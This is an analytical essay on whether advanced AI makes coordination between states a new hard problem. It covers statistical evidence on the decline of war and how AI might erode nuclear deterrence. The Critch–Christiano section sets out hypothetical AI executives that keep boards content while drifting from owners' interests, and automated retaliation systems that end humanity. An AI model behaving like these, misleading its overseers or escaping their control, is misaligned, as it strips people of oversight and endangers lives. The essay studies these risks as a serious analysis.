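# Advanced AI, coordination between states and the decline of war

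## The question and the ideas it depends on

States coordinate when they make and keep agreements that leave each of them better off than a war or an unrestrained arms race would. Arms control treaties are a familiar example. Researchers disagree about how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will affect such coordination. Some expect keeping the peace to become a new and unusually hard problem. Others expect it to remain an ordinary one, either because they think AI systems will do much of the coordinating or because they think war between states has been growing rarer for reasons that will last.

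Suppose two rival powers are developing AI. Each expects AI to change their relative strength within a few years, but neither knows in whose favour. Each can race, putting money and talent into getting ahead and accepting less caution, or it can fight, or threaten to, while the balance still suits it, or the two can agree on limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two promises such an agreement might contain. The more ambitious is to keep the balance of power among the major states roughly where it is. The more modest is to let the balance shift but guarantee that no state's AI work will threaten another's sovereignty, above all by disabling its nuclear deterrent.

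Even a government that has no wish to attack anyone is tempted to race its rivals, because the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. If a country builds a missile shield purely to survive an attack, the shield also makes it safer for that country to attack others, so its neighbour builds more missiles.

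Agreement has a different weakness, because no world authority can enforce the promises states make to each other. Two companies that fall out over a contract can go to court, but no court could compel the United States or China. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that competition between the two countries for AI supremacy would not affect the deal. The broadcaster VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. If one side broke it, the other could do little more than complain, retaliate or walk away.

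### The exchange between Critch and Christiano

Two researchers who take the dangers of AI seriously argued over the underlying question in 2021. On 31 March, Andrew Critch, a mathematician by training, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person or machine is the cause. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, disputed it in the comments.

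In the longest of Critch's stories, companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs. Those that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it, and the most automated companies begin trading with one another faster than regulators or their own boards can follow. For years people enjoy very cheap goods, but eventually the companies' production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace with the machines, and both versions ended the same way. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because competitive pressure leads to the same outcome whichever companies or machines carry out the steps. Making one company's AI safer may therefore not prevent it.

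In Critch's "Flash War" story, two countries each build AI to monitor the other's arsenal and, hoping to deter an attack, set it to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. In a second version, human officers receive the detector's warnings and are under public orders to retaliate, and a false alarm still kills everybody. Critch grants that more reliable detectors would make this outcome less likely, but he puts part of the blame on the relationship between the two countries, which deter threats with threats, distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate.

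Christiano's reply relied on the idea of intent alignment. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said an AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. Such a system can still make mistakes. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys apples for someone who turns out not to want them. The assistant counts as aligned because it was trying to help. An aligned AI diplomat could likewise be bad at diplomacy, and it would be no more peaceful than the government it worked for.

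Christiano argued that the machines in Critch's company story fail this test. He saw an automated chief executive that keeps the board content from day to day, while drifting further from what the shareholders want, as a textbook case of misalignment. If that were fixed, he argued, the story wouldn't happen. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. He expected owners to deploy systems once they were reliable enough to give an edge over competitors, which is a lower standard than being safe for everyone when all the systems run at once.

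Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of a word. The rest was about how much a careful party loses by being careful, and Christiano thought it loses very little. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that the person's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his case.) He also remarked in passing that war has typically taken wealth away much faster than this kind of slow competition. For states, that remark matters more than the arithmetic, because a government that falls behind has to worry about what its rival will do with the lead.

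Christiano and Critch were closer on coordination than a summary of their positions suggests. Christiano read Critch as believing that coordination among AI systems is a "qualitatively different" problem from coordination among humans, or else that it is tied to the danger from AI in some distinctive way. Christiano himself thought that the problem among reasonably aligned systems is "very similar" to the one humans have always had. He also thought that helping existing people and institutions to coordinate generally does more good than technical research on how groups of AI agents interact.

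Critch answered that he did hold the view Christiano described, but he also accepted parts of the counterargument. He objected that Christiano undervalued technical inventions that change how people cooperate. He offered smart contracts, agreements that run as code on a blockchain, as a modest existing example. They are a fair example of a tool that lets people make more transparent promises, but weak evidence that AI systems face a coordination problem humans never had.

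They also agreed that people would handle most dangers better, including AI, if they could make mutually beneficial deals more often. Both thought AI could make cooperation easier or harder, and that work on making it easier was worth doing. Critch thought the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and he disowned the slogan that cooperation itself is the problem.

He was still worried, and in the same discussion he gave at least a 10% chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures loosen control over their technology, step by step, until humanity dies out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. These are one man's judgments, and the discussion relied on invented cases, most of them about companies. It shows where two careful people disagreed, but how far either argument applies to governments is a separate question.

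### Three readings of "a distinctive hard problem"

People who call coordination over AI a distinctive hard problem can mean at least three things by it.

They may mean that it differs in kind from anything states have coordinated on before. Some feature of AI systems, or of bargains over them, would then have no precedent, and diplomats' experience would be a poor guide. One possible example is that programs could inspect each other's code before making an agreement, whereas ambassadors have never been able to inspect each other's minds.

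A milder claim is that advanced AI makes the old problem of coordination between states harder. States still fear and distrust each other and are still tempted to break their promises, but more is at stake and they have less time to think. If so, history is still a guide, but its lessons need to be adjusted for the faster pace of events.

Or the difficulty may be that humans have to solve the problem before AI is able to help. Christiano drew a similar distinction in the interview with Filan. He said that wars in a future where machines do most of the thinking are problems for the civilisation humans will have become by then. He thought it reasonable to count them as AI risks in the sense that nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution. Other risks arrive early in the transition, when AI systems are not yet competent enough to do much about them, "so a lot of the work falls to us".

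His main worry about that early period was how humanity decides what it values, and he did not apply the point to war. But a war over who will lead in AI would fall in the same period, which may be short. Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete.

A person can accept one of these readings and reject another. Christiano comes close to doing so, since he denies that aligned systems face a new kind of problem but leaves the early problems to humans. Someone else might see nothing new in kind and still expect worse odds than during the Cold War. All three readings need to be tested, each against different evidence. Experiments in which AI models bargain with each other are the most useful evidence on whether the problem is new in kind. The record and theory of war are more useful for judging whether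 it is harder. The claim about timing depends on how soon governments can trust AI with such work, and on what they agree to in the meantime.

### Grounds for optimism and for pessimism

One reason for optimism is delegation, which here means having AI systems advise a state, negotiate for it, and verify or enforce its agreements. If AI comes to outperform people at most intellectual work, it should also become better than people at finding deals and predicting how a war would end. In a later interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano said he expects humanity to reduce war to very low levels eventually, and AI to get it there sooner by doing a lot of the thinking quickly. But he also expects separate states to keep competing militarily and economically for a long time, with AI systems acting for them, and something like a strong world government to emerge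 only in the very long run.

The other ground is the historical record. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but no major powers have fought directly on that scale since. If the causes of this restraint persist, AI will arrive when states already know how to avoid the worst wars. How strong the record looks depends partly on what one counts.

The Correlates of War project, whose data begin in 1816, counts a conflict as an interstate war only if it involves sustained combat between the regular armed forces of two or more states and kills at least 1,000 military personnel within twelve months (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). Russia's war with Ukraine is an example. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) also has a wider category, interstate conflict, which covers armed fighting between governments over territory or over who governs that causes at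 least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is an example.

UCDP defines a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year, including civilians who die in the fighting. A campaign of strikes on power stations and data centres might therefore count as a war under UCDP's definition well before it met a threshold that counts only military deaths. Neither dataset's interstate category includes a civil war merely because foreign governments help opposite sides, so a rivalry that two powers conduct through other countries' civil wars could leave little trace in either.

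The wider category of interstate conflict has recently grown, contrary to optimists' hopes. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports eight such conflicts in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since the series began in 1946.

Pessimists start from how quickly AI could shift power between states and how much would be at stake. A state with an early lead in AI could use it to build better AI sooner and to pull ahead in other technologies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats this feedback loop as a threat to nuclear deterrence. In the extreme case, a state would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states that feared a rival was about to gain such an advantage have in the past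 resorted to preventive war, fighting early because they expected to be weaker later.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on either hard to imagine. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. That last reason already looks weaker, since President Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" in Shenzhen in November 2026, as VOA reported. Still, a leader can use the word without believing that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage.

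A state leading in AI might try to calm its rivals by promising not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could make such a promise believable. The promise is unlikely to reassure rivals who feel sure that America will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. It has a much better chance if they are uncertain, because it then only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war. If that is right, the risk of war grows as the winner of the race becomes easier to predict.

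## Statistics on whether war between states has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that war is in decline. He argued that violence of nearly every kind, from murder to war between states, has fallen over time. For war he relied mainly on two observations. The great powers have avoided all-out war with one another since 1945, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "long peace". The share of the world's people who die in war each year has also trended downward. The book covers many centuries, but *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, notes that his case about war concentrates on the long peace and on the years after the Cold War, which he called the "New Peace".

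His statistical critics mostly accept that battle deaths have fallen since 1945, but they doubt that the risk of war has also fallen, because a run of good luck could have produced the same record.

### Why a long quiet period is weak evidence

Luck is a serious explanation because wars vary so much in size. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α for all wars above some minimum size. He also proposed that new wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both ideas against modern data in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) and found that they hold up well. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated α at 1.53.

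With that exponent, wars at least ten times as deadly as any given death toll are about 30% as common as wars that reach that toll, and wars at least a hundred times as deadly are about 9% as common. Few everyday quantities behave like this. Clauset imagines a country where Americans' heights follow a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a randomly ordered line of them would pass short people for a very long time, and could easily conclude that giants do not exist.

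In the dataset used in Spagat and van Weezel's *On the Decline of War* (2018), which includes civil wars, two of the 362 wars between the early nineteenth century and 1945 were at least as deadly as the First World War, or about 0.6%. If each new war has that chance of becoming so deadly, the world has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 200 more wars without another that deadly. So the risk can be serious even if no such war happens for generations. Pinker recognized this, and wrote that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

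### Tests that find no change

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether the long peace could be due to chance, using the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War dataset records between 1823 and 2003. The null hypothesis was that the process generating wars stayed the same throughout. Clauset simulated many alternative histories under this hypothesis by keeping the year in which each war began and drawing its size at random from the 95 real ones. Any war in a simulation could therefore be as deadly as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths.

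Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or about one every six years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He dates wars by their start, so the Second World War falls just before the quiet period. Yet 62% of his simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and quiet. The violence of 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began, was more unusual, but about 11% of the simulations matched it.

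Clauset's 62% is the probability of a similar quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. That is the right comparison if people noticed the long peace only because it was long. But someone who had a reason in 1945 to expect a change, such as the atomic bomb, would want the probability for those particular years. At the average rate for the whole record, 64 years should bring eight or nine large wars. If large wars arrive at random, there would be five or fewer about 15% of the time. The long peace therefore looks more unusual than the 62% suggests, but 15% is still above the 5% threshold that researchers usually apply.

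Clauset also calculated that if large wars kept arriving at the slow postwar rate, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to pass that threshold. Having no large wars at all after 2003 would have shortened that period by only a few decades, and Russia's war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

The test could easily miss a real improvement, because the data include only 95 wars, few of them large. Clauset acknowledges this and claims only that any change in the worldwide process cannot have been dramatic. Spagat and van Weezel add that rival hypotheses pass the test just as easily. For example, the data do not contradict the hypothesis that wars with more than five million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945.

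A worldwide count of wars is also an unreliable measure of relations between the great powers. Clauset suggests that peace among the mainly European powers may have coincided with more frequent war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the global total stayed level. If so, great-power relations could have changed a great deal without affecting the result of his test.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015) looked much further back in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collecting 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the fight against Islamic State. Their data include civil wars, civilian deaths and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They tested whether the largest conflicts occur at random and at a constant rate, and found no trend over the past 500 years, where the records are better.

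Conflicts with more than five million casualties occurred 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely, so sixty or seventy years without one is not unusual. Cirillo and Taleb also warn that historical averages understate the danger, because the worst possible war has not happened yet. After correcting for this, they estimate the expected toll of a very large conflict at about twice the average in the historical record.

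Cirillo and Taleb say that the evidence neither favours nor contradicts a structural change in violence. Elsewhere in the paper they write as if they had refuted the idea of a more peaceful world, but an inconclusive test cannot justify that claim. Spagat and van Weezel also object that Cirillo and Taleb have not let other researchers examine their dataset and never tested for a break at a particular date. For example, if a coin is fair for 500 tosses and then slightly biased for 65, a test on all 565 tosses will probably miss the bias.

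### A worked example with systemic wars

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller answered Pinker at length in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, which gives a chance of about 2% in any one year. Systemic wars are those that involve most of the great powers, as the two world wars did.

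If that rate has never changed, the chance of getting through one year without a systemic war is 0.98, and the chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is 0.98 to the power of 81, or about 0.19. A peace this long would therefore occur about one time in five even if the world were as dangerous as before. The chance drops below 5% only after 149 years, which is where Braumoeller's figure of about 150 comes from. By this calculation, the long peace would have to last until the 2090s to become statistically significant.

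The result depends heavily on the 2%, which comes from only about ten wars. The same arithmetic with other rates gives quite different answers:

| Yearly chance of a systemic war | Chance of 81 years without one | Years of peace needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 299 |
| 2% | 19% | 149 |
| 3% | 8% | 99 |
| 4% | 4% | 74 |

The long peace is already statistically significant if the true historical rate was 4%, but if the rate was 1%, the peace would have to outlast everyone alive today to become significant. Ten wars are too few to rule out either rate with much confidence, and including or excluding a borderline case such as the Seven Years' War could noticeably change the estimate.

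### How often states use force

Large wars are rare, so Braumoeller also counted how often states used force against each other. He included missile strikes and border skirmishes because any use of force could grow into a war (Mershon Center, *Is War Really Disappearing?*, 2013). The raw count stayed roughly level through the First World War and then rose steadily.

But the number of states rose too, and more states have more chances to fight. Braumoeller therefore divided the count by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight each other. He left out pairs like Bolivia and Botswana, which are small countries on different continents with no reason to fight. His null hypothesis was that states use force at a constant rate when they have the opportunity. After the adjustment, he found essentially no change in that rate over 200 years.

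Bear Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead*, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had wanted Pinker to be right. He had tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. Reiter (2020) reviewed the book in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* and agreed that interstate war did not become less frequent during the Cold War. Reiter and colleagues had built a dataset that includes postwar conflicts missing from the Correlates of War list, such as the fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s.

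Braumoeller's adjustment suits his question, which was whether people have become less warlike. He argued that as empires broke up, the world filled with countries that were smaller, weaker and farther apart, and that humanity deserves no credit for peace between countries that can't reach each other. The adjustment may be less suitable for estimating how likely a war is, because then it doesn't matter whether two countries are unable or unwilling to fight, at least until one of them acquires the means.

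### Tests that find a decline

Spagat and van Weezel reran Clauset's comparison, but they measured each war by battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, tried 1950 as well as 1945 as the dividing year, and added civil wars. Like Clauset, they tested the null hypothesis that war sizes before and after the dividing year come from the same distribution. Adjusting for population strengthened the evidence against that hypothesis, but not enough to formally reject it. Moving the dividing year to 1950 strengthened it further, and they could reject the hypothesis once they added civil wars as well. The results were similar across the two datasets they used.

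They note that their result does not contradict Clauset's. When they fitted power laws to the absolute sizes of interstate wars before and after 1945, the exponents were almost identical, at 1.54 and 1.55.

Adjusting for population matters so much because the world's population has grown so fast. A war that killed a million people would have killed 40 in every 100,000 in 1950, when the world had about 2.5 billion people, but only about 14 in every 100,000 in 2010. Clauset objects that dividing by world population makes the strange assumption that a war in Yemen should become more violent if Canada's population doubles. He says that over the past two centuries the adjustment nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if wars have stayed the same in absolute terms.

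Spagat and colleagues defend adjusting war deaths for population by comparing it with murder rates. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many murders as El Salvador but less than a sixteenth of its murder rate, and both facts are useful. Deaths per head are the right measure of a random person's risk of dying in battle. But how readily governments go to war matters more for coordination between states, and deaths per head are a poor guide to that, because a million deaths are no easier for the governments involved to accept when more people live elsewhere.

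Experts disagree about whether wars have become less lethal relative to world population. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that they have not. In a blog post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort plotted the 95 wars that Clauset had used and found a statistically significant downward trend in deaths per head.

The Chinese Civil War, which resumed in earnest in 1946, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, were both enormous. Moving the dividing line from 1945 to just after the Korean War began shifts both wars from the peaceful era to the violent one. There were historical reasons to see Korea as a turning point, but the choice is still uncomfortable because an analyst can always make the recent past look calmer by starting the later period just after a catastrophe.

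Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) tried to avoid this problem in *Statistical sightings of better angels* by estimating the date of any change from the data. They modelled wars of all sizes, using the Correlates of War's 95 interstate wars, whereas Clauset had concentrated on the largest. They found evidence that the distribution of war sizes had changed, most likely in 1950.

The date of the break remains very uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, though he still saw a clear difference between the wars before and after it. In his earlier blog post, which considered only wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the best candidate was February 1965, when the Vietnam War escalated. α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. This means that wars at least ten times as deadly as a given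 size went from about 35% as common as wars of at least that size to about 12%. This large improvement doesn't show up when the record is split at 1945.

Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, meaning that a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But he had picked the date because it gave the sharpest contrast, which makes the p-value too low. When he used a general test for a change at any date, he could not reject the hypothesis of no change. A version of the test designed to detect this kind of break gave a p-value of 0.06.

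Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found several breaks, including some in the early to middle nineteenth century. Spagat and colleagues report that the same analysis also found breaks in 1950 and around 1910, the latter just before the deadliest decades on record. If the process has changed several times, neither Clauset's constant rate nor the idea of steady progress is right, and the pattern that began in 1950 could also end.

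The strongest evidence for a decline comes from how often wars begin. Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths each. They argue that the older Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful because it leaves out belligerents that Britain and France did not recognise as states. The Correlates of War list contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European empires were conquering much of both regions.

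With those wars restored, about 1.34 conventional wars began each year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the 61 years from 1951 to 2011. Project Mars records 49, and the probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size of about 4,200 deaths, the corresponding probability is roughly 3%. For the largest wars, Spagat and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed. They calculate that, even for wars of median size and above, their method had less than an even chance of detecting a 30% slowdown, so its failure to detect a change in the largest wars is little evidence that there was none.

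Battle deaths are also an imperfect measure for comparing wars over such a long period. Better military medicine saves soldiers who would once have died, which makes recent wars look smaller. Spagat and colleagues accept this but point to a bias in the other direction. Disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did until the Second World War, and counts of battle deaths don't include the fall in deaths from disease.

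Project Mars includes wars in which at least one side was not a recognised state. Part of the decline therefore reflects the end of colonial conquest. That is real progress, but it doesn't show that rival governments have become better at settling disputes with each other.

### The conflicts of 2025

None of these studies uses data from after 2015, and events since then have been discouraging. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded eight interstate conflicts in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. According to Uppsala University, states took part in 65 armed conflicts altogether that year, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen of those passed 1,000 battle-related deaths, the most since 1992.

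Announcements from Uppsala and from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, name six of the eight pairs: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Israel and Syria, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia. The other two apparently belong to the regional conflict that PRIO describes as involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

These conflicts differ enormously in scale. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle-related deaths in the world. Uppsala also classes the fighting between Iran and Israel as a war. Thailand and Cambodia fought a border conflict, and Pakistan's clashes with its two neighbours were also mostly border conflicts. Such conflicts enter the count with as few as 25 deaths in a year. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that several dormant border disputes turned violent during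 the year.

Border clashes can still be dangerous. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and Braumoeller counted small uses of force because some of them escalate. But about half of the eight conflicts belong to the same crisis in the Middle East, so the eight are not independent signs of a breakdown. The world also has more than twice as many states as in 1946, so a count adjusted for the number of opportunities for conflict, as Braumoeller would want, would look less dramatic.

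Sources differ on the number of deaths in organised violence in 2025. Uppsala reports about 244,600, PRIO's announcement gives 245,000 and describes them as battle-related, and Rustad's summary gives more than 255,000. The lower total fits the components better. If 94,700 deaths were 62% of those in conflicts involving states, that category comes to about 153,000. Another 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians and about 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups, for a total of about 244,000. Rustad gives the same figures for the last two categories, so the extra 10,000 in her total may be an error or come from an earlier version of the data.

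PRIO's label is misleading, since nearly a third of the dead were civilians deliberately killed by armed groups or governments, most of them in Sudan. Deaths from such attacks rose by about 62,000 between 2024 and 2025, while PRIO puts the rise in total deaths at about 57,000. If PRIO's two totals cover the same categories, attacks on civilians, not war between states, account for the whole increase. The number of interstate conflicts and deaths from organised violence both rose in 2025, but largely for separate reasons.

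### Extrapolating from the record

Both optimists and pessimists can go wrong by extending a short trend. In July 2020, Reiter ended his review by observing that, apart from the murky conflict between Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone 17 years without an interstate war, the longest such period since before Napoleon. He suggested that Pinker's vision might merely have arrived late. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nineteen months later. The rise from two conflicts to four and then eight is an even shorter trend, and it is not a good reason to expect sixteen in 2026.

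The evidence on great-power war favours the optimists, but only modestly. Suppose an observer in 1945 thought it equally likely that the chance of a systemic war would stay at 2% a year or that it had just fallen to 0.2%. Eighty-one years without such a war had about a 19% chance of happening in the first case and 85% in the second, so the observer should now put about 81% on the lower rate.

This evidence shifts the odds substantially even though it fails the usual test of significance, so a result that isn't significant can still be informative. Over the next twenty years, the higher rate implies a 33% chance of a systemic war and the lower rate about 4%. Weighting the two gives roughly 9%, which is still a serious risk, and most of it comes from the possibility that nothing has changed since 1945. The starting odds are invented, and someone with stronger reasons to believe in the long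 peace would get a lower number.

The case for a decline is weaker for interstate conflict in general. Conventional wars have begun less often since 1950, and very large ones have killed a smaller share of the world's population. But Braumoeller found no lasting fall in how readily states use force when they have the chance, and the count for 2025 is no evidence of one.

It is harder to say whether any of these rates will hold once AI begins to change the balance of power. Clauset found that his numbers stayed steady from 1823 to 2003 despite huge changes in population, trade, communications and weapons, and he called this a mystery he couldn't explain. If he is right, the natural starting assumption is that AI won't change the rate much either, but his model still gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. If Cunen and colleagues are right, the sizes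 of wars changed within living memory, and a new technology could change them again in either direction.

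## The causes of peace since 1945 and what AI may do to them

A trend continues only as long as its causes do, so anyone who expects the long peace to survive advanced AI needs to explain what caused it as well as show that war has declined. Cato Unbound's *A More Secure World?* (2011) attributed the drop in armed conflicts after the Cold War to forces that would probably persist or grow stronger. But by 2025 the number of conflicts involving states had reached a postwar record, so those forces had either weakened or never been strong enough to prevent this.

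Scholars usually propose five causes: nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy, a norm against conquest, and international orders led by one power or bloc. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, Clauset said researchers had shown convincingly that democracy, alliances, trade and international organisations apparently reduce the risk of war. But because his tests found no change in the worldwide record of wars, he thinks there is a limit to how large their effect can be.

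### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power can deter an attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker in return. During the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur wanted to invade China and use nuclear weapons there. President Truman refused, partly because he feared a Soviet nuclear response, according to the Hoover Institution. Lyndon Johnson later rejected his generals' advice to invade North Vietnam because he feared a world war with China, which by then had nuclear weapons. Both wars went on, but they stayed smaller than they might have been, which a study that counts only how often wars begin would not show.

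Such studies have had trouble measuring the effect anyway. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that war becomes far less likely when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons, and more likely when only one does. Its results implied that two nuclear powers were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure that Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller attributed to a computational error after rerunning the analysis. Using methods they considered more suitable, they reported in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2013) that such pairs are not significantly less likely to fight. They point out that nuclear powers have other reasons to avoid war with each other, since most of them are far apart and even a conventional war between great powers would be ruinously expensive.

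Bell and Miller's test could easily have missed a large effect of nuclear weapons, because today's nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs and most pairs of states never fight. Critics have also disputed the decision to pool all pairs of states, and at least one reanalysis found a deterrent effect.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think the findings are mixed because earlier researchers overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight each other through third parties. When they included it, they found that pairs of nuclear powers are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Deterrence may have led some rivals to fight through other countries' wars instead of directly.

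Nuclear powers have occasionally fought each other directly. India and Pakistan did so at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* identifies only one other case, the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), said this called the logic of nuclear deterrence into question (Ara, 2026). But the fighting stopped after four days, which is roughly what deterrence theory would have predicted.

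The agreements and promises that support nuclear deterrence are weakening. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. For the first time in more than 50 years, no treaty caps the two largest arsenals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). SIPRI (2026) reports that all nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025, and that American promises to protect allies with nuclear weapons are losing credibility.

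In November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they set out no steps towards limits. Five nuclear powers had made the same declaration in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

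### Finding submarines and saving time

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of trying. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V must be at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

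If I is small enough to ignore, an attacker with a 10% chance of success needs a prize nine times as large as the damage it risks. With a 50% chance, the prize need only equal the damage, and with a 90% chance it need only be one-ninth as large. The damage could be the loss of most of a country's cities, so even a prize worth one-ninth as much would be hard to find.

AI matters here mainly because it could make a nuclear first strike more likely to prevent retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI-based intelligence work could make it much easier to find submarines and missiles, and that autonomous weapons could quickly disable the command systems a government needs to order retaliation. A first strike would still be extremely risky, because no state can rehearse destroying every enemy submarine at once, and a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

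But governments will start to worry that their submarines can be found long before anyone can reliably find them. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that nuclear powers with this worry will move towards hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous warnings more seriously. AI could therefore raise the risk of accidental war well before it makes a deliberate first strike attractive.

A threatened state can adapt only slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI compresses decades of research on detecting submarines into a few years, a new submarine could be vulnerable on its first patrol.

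Some strategists would automate the nuclear response because there is so little time to decide. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin, who argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little warning that America may need an automated response system run by AI. Very few scholars want machines to decide on nuclear use. Sceptics cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Such a program is only as reliable as the reports officials feed into it, and officials tend to write more alarming reports when they are afraid.

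AI could also make warning systems more reliable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, or almost three a week. Software that ruled out false alarms sooner would give leaders more time to think.

Less secure arsenals might make states more careful. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the chance of conventional war, because states have more reason to avoid a small fight if it could end in a nuclear strike. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how much rarer crises become and how much more likely each one is to turn nuclear, and nobody knows either number. If better detection of arsenals halved the number of crises but tripled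 the chance that each one turned nuclear, the risk of nuclear war would rise by half.

Governments have deliberately protected deterrence before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how both superpowers came to see missile defences as a threat to the balance between them and restricted such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Rivals today could similarly promise not to use AI to hunt each other's submarines. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States left the treaty in 2002 and is now investing in Golden Dome, a missile shield for its own territory.

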